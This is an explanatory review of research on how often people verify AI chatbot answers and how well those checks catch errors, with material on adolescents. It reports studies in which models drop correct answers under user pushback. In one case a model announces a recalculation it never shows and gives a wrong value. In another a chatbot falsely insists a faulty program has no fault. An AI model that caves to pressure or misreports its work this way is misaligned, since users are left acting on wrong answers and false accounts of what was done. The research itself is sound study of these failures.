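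In April 2026, the Policy Institute at King's College London asked students and workers how often they check AI output before using it for study or work, for example by looking at original sources. Of the 899 students, 43% said they usually or always check and 19% said they rarely or never do. Of the 837 workers, 44% said usually or always and 25% said rarely or never.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, collected written answers from 187 users of ChatGPT and similar models, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. They report that 38% of these users always verify the model's output, 51% do so selectively and 11% never do.

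| Survey | Who answered | Always check | Never check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | American adults who use AI at least monthly | 1% | 4% |
| The Policy Institute at King's College London | British students who use AI | 15% | 4% |
| The Policy Institute at King's College London | British workers who use AI | 20% | 10% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Mostly German and Swiss users | 38% | 11% |

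The share of people who "always" check ranges from 1% to 38%. Real differences in behaviour alone can't explain so wide a range, so the wording of the questions and the choice of participants must account for much of it. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and showed participants an example of a hallucination during the survey, which may have made some of them more cautious. Some participants also said that they always verify ChatGPT's output but admitted that they rely on its summaries without question.

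People have a reason to overstate how much they check, because they know they should. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5% said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 30% said they check regularly. Another 35% said they check sometimes, and 35.5% said rarely or never, although F-Secure's summary applies the 35.5% only to answers that sound confident. People may also remember a check that exposed a mistake better than the many answers they accepted without checking.

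Even if respondents answered honestly, these surveys would probably overstate c, because they cover checks on all answers, including those that already looked suspicious. If people mainly check answers that look odd, they will check errors they didn't notice less often than they check answers in general.

### The reasons they give

People's explanations match the terms of the cost-benefit formula fairly well, and many say they consider the possible loss. A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants described checking more when a mistake would matter more, and one wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% said that important or high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check. In Pyae's survey of 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily, 68% said they always verify facts, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output,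 and only 37% creative ideas.

If people do check more carefully when a task is more sensitive, their checks prevent more harm than the number of errors they catch would suggest. F-Secure claims that people put no more effort into checking sensitive tasks than other tasks, but its report has no breakdown by task to support this. None of these surveys observed whether people check a medical answer more carefully than a recipe.

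Users' decisions to check also depend on how likely they think an error is, which they seem to judge mainly by how an answer reads. In F-Secure's survey, 47% of respondents said that they don't question a response further if it sounds right. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Many wrong answers read as well as right ones, so users who follow this rule leave the most convincing errors unchecked.

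Others doubt that a check would work. In F-Secure's survey, the most common obstacle was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), while 19% cited the time it takes and 15% didn't know how to check. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users, a 23-year-old said she would open a source but probably not go through it if she was in a rush, because that would mean "extra work".

Some people see no reason to check. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study said, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable", and another trusted that its information came from "valid Google sources". These two users believed the error rate was close to zero because they misunderstood where the answers come from.

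### What the logs record

Records of behaviour don't rely on users to describe their own habits accurately. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for its *AI Fluency Index* (2026). An AI model judged which of 11 useful habits appeared in each conversation. The rarest was checking facts and claims that matter, which appeared in 8.7% of conversations.

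Users checked facts even less often when Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's word for output such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. They did so in 5.5% of the 1,209 conversations with artifacts and in 9.2% of the 8,621 without them. They also questioned Claude's reasoning less often (13% against 16%), although they gave more detailed instructions. Anthropic suggests that work that looks finished may discourage questions. It also notes that people designing a web page may care less about facts, and that users may test a program or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat.

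The biggest weakness of these logs is that they miss every check made outside the conversation, such as searching for the claim in another browser tab or comparing the answer with what the user already knows. In Warren and colleagues' survey, looking things up online was among the most common ways of checking, so the logs may miss most of the checking people do.

Other features of the logs inflate the figure. Anthropic counted conversations instead of answers, so a single check marks a conversation with many answers as checked. It also left out very short exchanges. Among the conversations it kept, people questioned Claude's reasoning in 18% of those where they refined their request but only 3% of those where they did not, so quick questions may get even less scrutiny. However, some conversations, such as those about a poem, contain few facts to check. The overall figure of 8.7% is therefore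 a poor estimate of c, but it shows that people seldom use the chat itself for checking.

Browsing data can capture some of the checks that chat logs miss. The Pew Research Center followed the online activity of 900 American adults in March 2025, including nearly 69,000 Google searches. Some of these searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary that Google places above the ordinary results. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. When a summary appeared, they clicked a source inside it 1% of the time. They also ended their browsing session more often after searches with a summary (26%) than after searches without one (16%).

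So in at least nine out of ten searches with a summary, people opened neither an ordinary result nor a cited source. They might have typed a new search, read the short extracts on the results page or already known the answer. Many of the clicks were probably not checks, since people also click to buy something or read more. The comparison between searches with and without summaries is uncertain too, because Google may show summaries mainly for questions that are easy to answer in a few lines. But the 1% figure does not depend on that comparison, and it suggests that people rarely use citations to check a summary.

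### An experiment that tracked the checks

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did inside and outside a chatbot conversation. They gave 199 adults, recruited online and with an average age of 46, six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically with each question. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, with the wrong answers assigned to questions at random.

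The questions were obscure, and web sources conflict on most of them. One was which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but some participants saw the answer "Asian elephants", which passed a similar test later and became more famous for it. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search or visit any other site. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

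Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 opened at least one page that was not an AI tool for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for only some. Yet when Yazan and colleagues later asked participants how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. Some of these descriptions may still be accurate, since a condition such as "when I don't know the subject" would have applied to all six questions.

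An error in the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether participants opened an outside page, though the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a modest difference in either direction. This fits the evidence on reading, since participants rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 and so had little knowledge to help them notice a mistake. They also did not check outside pages more often as the task went on, even though half of the answers were wrong. Those who never looked outside the chat had little chance of learning that so many were wrong.

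In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open outside pages. Pyae's survey, by contrast, found no link between how much people said they trusted chatbots and how often they said they double-checked (a correlation of 0.01). One respondent wrote that they usually trust the chatbot but "always check the response". Yazan and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of behaviour because they recorded the checks. However, they measured trust after the task, so the link may partly reflect people losing trust when their checks exposed wrong answers.

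People were also more likely to open outside pages for questions they considered hard for a chatbot, as the cost-benefit formula predicts. But this result has the same problem, because they rated the difficulty after answering, when a conflict between sources might already have convinced them that the question was hard. Doubting the chatbot did not help them overall. Those who thought a question was too hard for it did better when its answer was wrong and worse when it was right, and the loss was somewhat larger than the gain.

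Opening more non-AI pages did not make participants more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. People who consulted more AI tools, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, were more accurate overall. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these tools, so the tools may not have been the reason. Participants who knew more AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

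Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Warmth did not change how often people checked. People agreed more often with the warm chatbot when it was wrong, which Yazan and colleagues treat as a particular danger of warmth. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

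For any one question, about 55% of participants opened at least one non-AI page. People would probably check less often at home, because the search button encouraged participants to check, they earned a small reward for accuracy, and they knew the extension was recording them. Many people also left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

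Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to check depends mainly on the user and hardly at all on the answer. Their data support this for obscure questions with equal stakes. But every question carried the same ten-pence reward, so the experiment could not test whether people check more when the stakes are higher, as many say they do.

If people do divide into those who check and those who don't, an average value of c hides the difference between them. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, and that users catch none of the errors by reading, find half of them by checking and avoid every error they find. If everyone checked a random 55% of answers, each person would act on wrong answers about 3.6% of the time. If 55% of people checked everything and 45% checked nothing, the average would be the same, but the checkers would act on wrong answers 2.5% of the time and the others, protected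 only by the chatbot's accuracy, 5% of the time.

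## What happens when users check, and what they do next

A check stops a wrong answer only if it reveals the error (v in the formula for residual error) and the user then doesn't act on the answer (a). The outcome depends heavily on how the user checks. Users can open a source the answer cites, search the web, question the same chatbot or ask another one, and each method can fail.

### Opening the cited source

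The easiest way for users to check a claim is to follow the link beside it, but this helps only if the linked page contains the fact. In the EBU's audit, almost a third of answers had a significant sourcing problem. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews and found that about half contained facts that the cited pages did not support.

Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, according to Search Engine Land. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the links did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. The Miami Herald describes one case in which the links for a claim about the opening of the Bob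 Marley Museum included a travel blog with inexact information and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year, so a user who opened both pages could not have settled the date.

A cited page's failure to mention a fact is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In the February test, about 91 of every 100 answers were right, and about 51 of those lacked full support. At most 9 could have been both wrong and without full support. A user who rejected every answer without full support would therefore have rejected more than five right answers for each wrong one. However, full support is a strict standard, since a page may confirm the date a user cares about but omit some other detail in the summary.

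These figures don't give v for this route, because v depends on how often a cited page exposes a wrong answer. Some pages would. For example, anyone who opened the 2006 article behind Copilot's answer about a bird flu vaccine trial could have seen its date. But if the page doesn't address the point, the user learns nothing, and if it contains the same mistake, checking it makes the wrong answer look more credible.

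### Searching the web

A new search lets the user look beyond the sources the chatbot picked. But the first thing on the results page may be an AI summary, and a user who reads only that is comparing one language model's answer with another's. If the chatbot is Gemini and the search engine is Google, both answers come from the same family of models. The Miami Herald also notes that Google may generate a right summary and a wrong one for the same query seconds apart.

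Ordinary search results can be a much better safeguard. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from spring 2023 in which 90 Americans chose vehicles for a delivery service. In each of five rounds, participants saw two SUVs and had to pick the one with more cargo space for its length. Of the participants, 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose, and the rest used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. In the first four rounds, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The group with the AI tool took about half as long per round (1.6 minutes against 3.4).

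The fifth round included the Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. With ordinary search, 93% of participants still chose correctly, but only 47% of the 51 people using the AI tool did. The other 27 all received a wrong answer and acted on it, and none of them asked about the doubtful figure again. The 24 who chose correctly had received right answers, often because they had reworded the question or split it into several queries. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

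The 93% shows that the correct figure was easy to find. It is not an estimate of v, because the people using the search engine had not first read a wrong answer.

In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first in the last round, so that asking again would produce the right figures. Only 26% of participants who saw plain text chose correctly in that round, because most decided after one query. When the tool marked its least certain figures in red, more people asked again and 53% chose correctly. When it also marked the more certain figures in green, 58% did.

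Physics students also did slightly better with a search engine than with a chatbot. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2024), Krupp, Steinert and colleagues gave 39 students of physics and related subjects half an hour to solve four problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. The 12 students with a search engine averaged 1.83 points out of 12, and the 27 with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) averaged 1.04. Both groups did badly, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning students at random, so the difference is weak evidence that search is the better tool.

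The students' ratings of ChatGPT's replies are more informative. Students marked 47% of the replies they rated as "good", but two physicists judged only about 22% to be correct, and 57% of the replies marked "good" were wrong. The students could often tell correct replies from wrong ones. They marked 91% of the correct replies as "good", and the published figures imply that they marked only about a third of the wrong ones as "good". But most replies were wrong, and rejecting a wrong solution did not give the students a correct one. In 62% of cases, the student's final answer came from ChatGPT.

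Students using ChatGPT pasted in the problem unchanged in 42% of their prompts, while students using a search engine did so in only 4% of their queries. People get better search results when they work out what they need to know, such as a formula, and that work may help them notice when a solution makes no sense.

Searching does not help if the user picks poor pages or can't decide between conflicting ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment on obscure questions, people who opened more outside pages were no more accurate. Lessons in lateral reading are meant to help users choose which pages to trust. They teach users to check a claim by leaving the page and seeing what independent sources say.

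### Asking "are you sure?"

The quickest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. This gives the model no new information, so it helps only if the model does better on a second attempt. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. In separate runs, they replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

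| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
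| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, and fewer when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its right answers when asked, but abandoned 71% of them when told it was wrong. All four models failed to correct most of their wrong answers under either challenge. Some of those answers may have changed to different wrong ones. The table doesn't include such changes, but they could still alert an attentive user.

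Suppose a user asks 100 questions, gets 5 wrong answers, replies "Are you sure?" to every answer, and accepts whatever comes back. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3 Pro would correct about one wrong answer and replace about one right answer with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would correct fewer than one and replace six or seven right answers with wrong ones. GPT-5.2 would also correct fewer than one, but would replace about 51. The questions in the table were hard, and models probably keep their answers to easier questions more often, so these numbers are too pessimistic for daily use. But when most first answers are right, even a small tendency to abandon right answers can cancel the benefit of asking.

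*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied eleven models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to give way to its user. Each conversation contained a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback from a user. The study measured the effect of the pushback by comparing each conversation with a matching version that left out that line.

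The first set of questions were 240 short moral scenarios. The models that changed their verdicts most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that changed most when a user merely disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident contrary opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. On average, the effect of a contrary opinion was about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's own answers had varied than on those where it had always given the same verdict.

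Huang and Zhang did not treat the scenarios' consensus verdicts as the truth, so they also used arithmetic problems to tell corrections from mistakes. Two Anthropic models behaved very differently on these problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% after most of the civil challenges. About nine in ten of the replies with calculations after those challenges reached the right answer. After a mild challenge, it was 65 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and after a contrary opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one conversation it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new value that was also wrong.

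Users can make some use of this difference by trusting a changed answer more when the reply includes new working they can follow, and very little when it only apologizes. This helps less with a date or a name, where there is nothing to recalculate. Most of the models did little or no reasoning before they replied, so chatbots that reason at length may respond differently.

Some chatbots instead defend a mistake. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot failed several times to repair a faulty program, then claimed that the program had no fault, which would mean that the exercise had no solution. A beginner could easily believe this and blame the teacher.

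*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that training a model not to abandon right answers without new information can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones when it sees relevant evidence. Developers therefore can't solve both problems just by training models to stand firm.

Users who show a chatbot evidence face a related risk, because their evidence may be bad. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,052 exam questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option, without any social pressure, and asked again. GPT-5.1 gave up its right answer 23% of the time, and the rates for the other models ranged from 17.5% to 97%. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, its rate rose to 30%. The models again ran without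 extended reasoning. Still, a user who pastes in a mistaken forum post could talk a chatbot out of a right answer and then take its agreement as confirmation.

### Asking a second chatbot

A second chatbot is a useful check to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

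Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make two models that both answered correctly count as sharing an error. But a similar pattern appears in predictions of future events, which are scored against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Asking all three models was only slightly more informative than asking one.

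Asking the same chatbot again in a new conversation has a similar weakness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from a range of models on hard science and mathematics problems. A model often gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, and these errors recurred across models from different companies more often than chance would predict.

Agreement between chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but disagreement is still a useful warning. Suppose the second chatbot is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that in 60% of those cases they give the same wrong answer, as in the exam data. The second chatbot would repeat 30% of the first one's errors and contradict the other 70%. That 70% would be a good value for v if the user could tell which chatbot was right, but someone who doesn't know the subject has to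 resolve the disagreement some other way. Yazan and colleagues' experiment did not settle whether consulting more AI tools makes people more accurate.

### Learners with a textbook, a search engine and a bonus

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how many errors people catch when checking is easy and pays. The researchers built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors on the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as they saw fit. They also had an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with any reply by clicking a button under it, and they were offered a small bonus for doing so.

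Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered participants' confidence in their ability to learn the subject.

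The 15% includes both errors people recognised by reading and errors they found by checking. It may be somewhat low, since people can notice an error without reporting it. But if many had worked around the errors without reporting them, their accuracy would not have fallen by half. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning it lacked full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Such differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

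Interviews and survey answers suggest why participants found so few errors. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. Beginners who follow this rule will rarely check, because they know too little to notice many conflicts. Others accepted the chatbot's answers without checking because they assumed it knew better than they did, particularly when the topic was new to them. Its fluent, confident style encouraged this. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

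These explanations mostly concern whether users decide to check. The detection rate was therefore probably low more because users didn't check than because their checks failed, and a better textbook or search engine would not have helped much.

Participants with less chatbot experience and those whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. The errors reduced accuracy on the practice problems most for women and for participants who knew less about statistics beforehand. A school that tracked only who reports errors could therefore overlook some of the students most harmed by them.

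Li suggests that teachers keep chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and introduce the chatbots later, for example when students revise for a test. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether changing the chatbot's style would help.

### Acting on the result

Users who check an answer and find the right one still have to give up the wrong one. People tend to stay close to the first figure or answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although the number on the wheel had nothing to do with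 the question. Chatbot users have more reason to stay close to the first answer, since it is usually right.

The first answer can also distort the search a user runs to check it. Someone who received the wrong answer about Asian elephants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment might search for "elephants mirror test". They would find many accurate pages about elephants recognising themselves in a mirror and might take these as confirmation, even though the question was which animals did so first. Searching for the original question, without mentioning elephants, would be more likely to lead to the dolphins that did so earlier.

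People may also use an answer they don't trust because they have no time to find a better one. Some of the physics students in Krupp and colleagues' study said the time limit had forced them to compromise between speed and correctness, and that they tried to hand more of the work to ChatGPT as time ran out. A student with an essay due in an hour is in much the same position, and may not correct an error even after spotting it.

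Errors may do less harm when people notice them and have time to deal with them. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for twelve mathematics problems. One group received correct feedback from a language model, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that was always wrong, and one received none. The learners answered the same questions before and after.

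Learners who received only correct feedback and those who received only wrong feedback both improved more than learners who received no feedback. The group that received only wrong feedback also spent more time on the problems and felt more confused. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, worked harder to make sense of the problems and learned from the effort.

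This result is hard to apply to ordinary chatbots, which are usually right and so give people much less reason for suspicion. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant improvement, although this alone does not prove that mixed feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong. In Li and colleagues' study, where participants reported few of the errors, accuracy fell by half. The two studies suggest that an error can be harmless or even useful to learners who notice it, but not to those who don't.

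Users can also make a bad decision after getting good information. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance or stay at home. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

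Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases and the right course of action in 56%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 45%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out details the model needed, and they sometimes failed to use the model's correct suggestions.

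The trial tested models from 2024, and newer ones may prompt users for missing details more often. Even so, some of Bean and colleagues' participants had the right answer in their conversation and still chose something else. The formula for residual error leaves out this kind of harm because it counts only wrong answers that users act on.

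## How well do adolescents catch errors?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were adults, but a safety argument that relies on users also has to cover adolescents. In *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about 32% of adolescents said they used AI for school or work often or very often, compared with 17% of their parents.

Very few experiments have tested whether people under 18 catch factual errors in real chatbot answers. The closest study tested 36 students aged 18 or 19. Studies of younger people have measured related skills, such as noticing a vague reply or a mistake on a web page, so they give only indirect evidence of how many wrong chatbot answers a 14-year-old would catch.

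### ChatGPT's answers to eight puzzles

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. ChatGPT had produced the wrong answers itself. Puppart and Aru had tried out several puzzles and kept some on which it gave a wrong answer that looked trustworthy at first. The puzzles came from a competition for pupils in grades 7 and 8, so the students had already learned the mathematics they needed.

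Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they chose from four other options. They believed the study was about motivation, so they had no special reason to look for mistakes.

The 36 students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 28.5% of the right ones. All but two students accepted at least one wrong answer. The acceptance rate was similar for all four wrong answers, ranging from 47% to 58%.

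Students could have spotted some of the mistakes without outside knowledge, but only by following ChatGPT's working. In one puzzle, four people were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old in some order, but the working included an age of 6. In another, it gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams. More than half of the students accepted each of these answers.

Students who rejected a wrong answer often failed to find the right one. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but then solved the puzzle 22 times. Only 15% of all ChatGPT's wrong answers ended in a correct solution. Across all eight puzzles, the students were right 43% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting every ChatGPT answer.

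That comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the options shown after a rejection left out ChatGPT's answer, so a student who rejected a right answer could no longer choose it. But even if they had solved those puzzles as often as the others, they would have been right only about 48% of the time.

### A four-minute lesson

Before the puzzles, Puppart and Aru randomly assigned the students to read one of two texts. Nineteen read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real hallucinations. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The longer text took an average of 4.3 minutes to read, and the introduction took 0.9 minutes.

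Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, and this difference was significant. Sensitivity follows from these averages:

With the literacy text: d′ = z(0.513) − z(0.368) = 0.033 − (−0.336) = 0.37

With the introduction only: d′ = z(0.441) − z(0.191) = −0.148 − (−0.874) = 0.73

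| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy text (19 students) | 51% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Introduction only (17 students) | 44% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The students who read the literacy text were readier to doubt ChatGPT but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The sample is tiny, though, so the estimates are imprecise. Based on the published averages and spreads, the text's effect on the acceptance of wrong answers could be anything from a 27-percentage-point decrease to a 13-point increase. The increase in rejected right answers could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 points. The fall in sensitivity is about as large as its standard error (roughly 0.34), so it could easily be due to chance. However, the data make a large improvement in sensitivity unlikely.

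The results also depend on a few puzzles. Students rejected two of ChatGPT's right answers more than 40% of the time and the other two only 14% of the time, so a different selection could have changed the rates considerably. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the literacy text. This removed careless readers from only one group, so if the exclusion had any effect, it should have made the text look more effective.

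One plausible explanation is that the text made students averse to ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this because such an aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points in their sample, and the experiment was too small to rule out a larger fall.

The study also suggests that fast thinking contributes to over-reliance, since students who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41). But students who took longer over the right answers rejected more of those (0.35), so slower students were more doubtful of both kinds of answer, perhaps because some tried to solve the puzzle before deciding.

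Together, the 36 students had a sensitivity of about 0.5. The adults who judged medical replies in Shekar and colleagues' experiment had about the same sensitivity, while the engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's study did much better on physics problems. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the Estonian students were not clearly worse than adults.

Sensitivity this low helps little when errors are rare. If 5% of answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, even a reader with the higher sensitivity of 0.73 would do best to accept nearly every answer.

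### Vague answers in a science lesson

Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, studied younger pupils and a different weakness of chatbot answers. At four French schools, 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to work on six science problems each, and rated how much each reply helped them. Abdelghani and colleagues classed the same replies as strong if they were clear and explained something, such as a mechanism, and as weak if they were vague or circular, or gave only an isolated fact.

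Pupils rated 71.4% of the weak replies as useful and 75.9% of the strong ones. Their average sensitivity was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Only 16 of the 63 pupils agreed with the researchers' classification more than 70% of the time.

A weak reply may not contain anything false, so these figures do not show how many factual errors the pupils would have caught. The rating scale may also make the pupils look worse at judging replies than they were. The 71.4% counts the middle of the three ratings as approval, but that rating meant a reply was general or incomplete and did not fully help, which is a fair description of a weak reply.

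The pupils could ask ChatGPT as many questions as they liked, but only 14 of them asked any follow-up questions, 22 in total. At the end of each task they explained the science in their own words, and on average they succeeded in about half of the tasks.

Pupils' judgements also had little effect on what they did. Each problem came with a suggested question for ChatGPT, sometimes a deliberately poor one, and pupils judged whether it was good. They then used 85% of the suggestions they had judged good and 76% of those they had judged bad. These figures concern questions rather than answers, so they don't measure a, the share of recognised errors that a user avoids acting on. But they suggest that a may be low for pupils with a classroom task to finish, since typing in a ready-made question takes less effort than thinking of a better one.

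Pupils who had a more positive attitude to AI, or who felt more confident that they already knew the topic, were worse at telling strong replies from weak ones. Abdelghani and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the subject did not protect pupils. But they measured only how much pupils thought they knew and did not test their knowledge. A pupil who wrongly feels sure of a topic has little reason to be dissatisfied with a vague explanation.

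### Errors on web pages

Brown and Gummerum (2025), in *Trust issues*, tested a much larger group with planted errors of fact, though on web pages instead of in a chatbot's answers. Their 375 participants in England were aged 11 to 20. Each read two pairs of pages, one about octopus intelligence and one about antibiotic resistance. Every pair contained an accurate page and a page with four errors. One pair had typing errors, and the other had errors of meaning, which conflict with facts or logic.

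After each pair of pages, participants answered four questions on which the pages disagreed, so their answers showed which page they trusted. Brown and Gummerum then told them that some pages might have contained errors and asked them to click on any they could find.

| Age group | Typing errors found (of 4) | Errors of meaning found (of 4) | Participants who found no errors of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
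| 11–16 | 2.1–2.2 | 0.8–1.2 | 45–60% |
| 16–20 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.2–1.3 | 30–42% |

Even when they were looking for mistakes, both age groups found fewer than a third of the errors of meaning. Chatbot users usually aren't told to look for mistakes, but a short chatbot answer might be easier to inspect than the long pages participants had to scroll through. Brown and Gummerum did not count clicks on correct passages as false alarms, so these figures cannot separate the ability to tell errors from correct text from a readiness to doubt.

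The questions about conflicting claims avoid that problem because the adolescents had to choose between an accurate page and an inaccurate one. When the inaccurate page contained errors of meaning, the older group took 59% to 65% of their answers from the accurate page, while the younger group did no better than chance. The older group's result corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for adults who compared right and wrong chatbot answers.

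More than 60% of participants did not mention accuracy when they explained which page they had used. Many talked about layout, colour, pictures or how easy the page was to read. Those who mentioned accuracy were more likely to trust the accurate page. But Brown and Gummerum asked for reasons only after the search for errors, so some participants may have made up a reason for a choice they had barely thought about.

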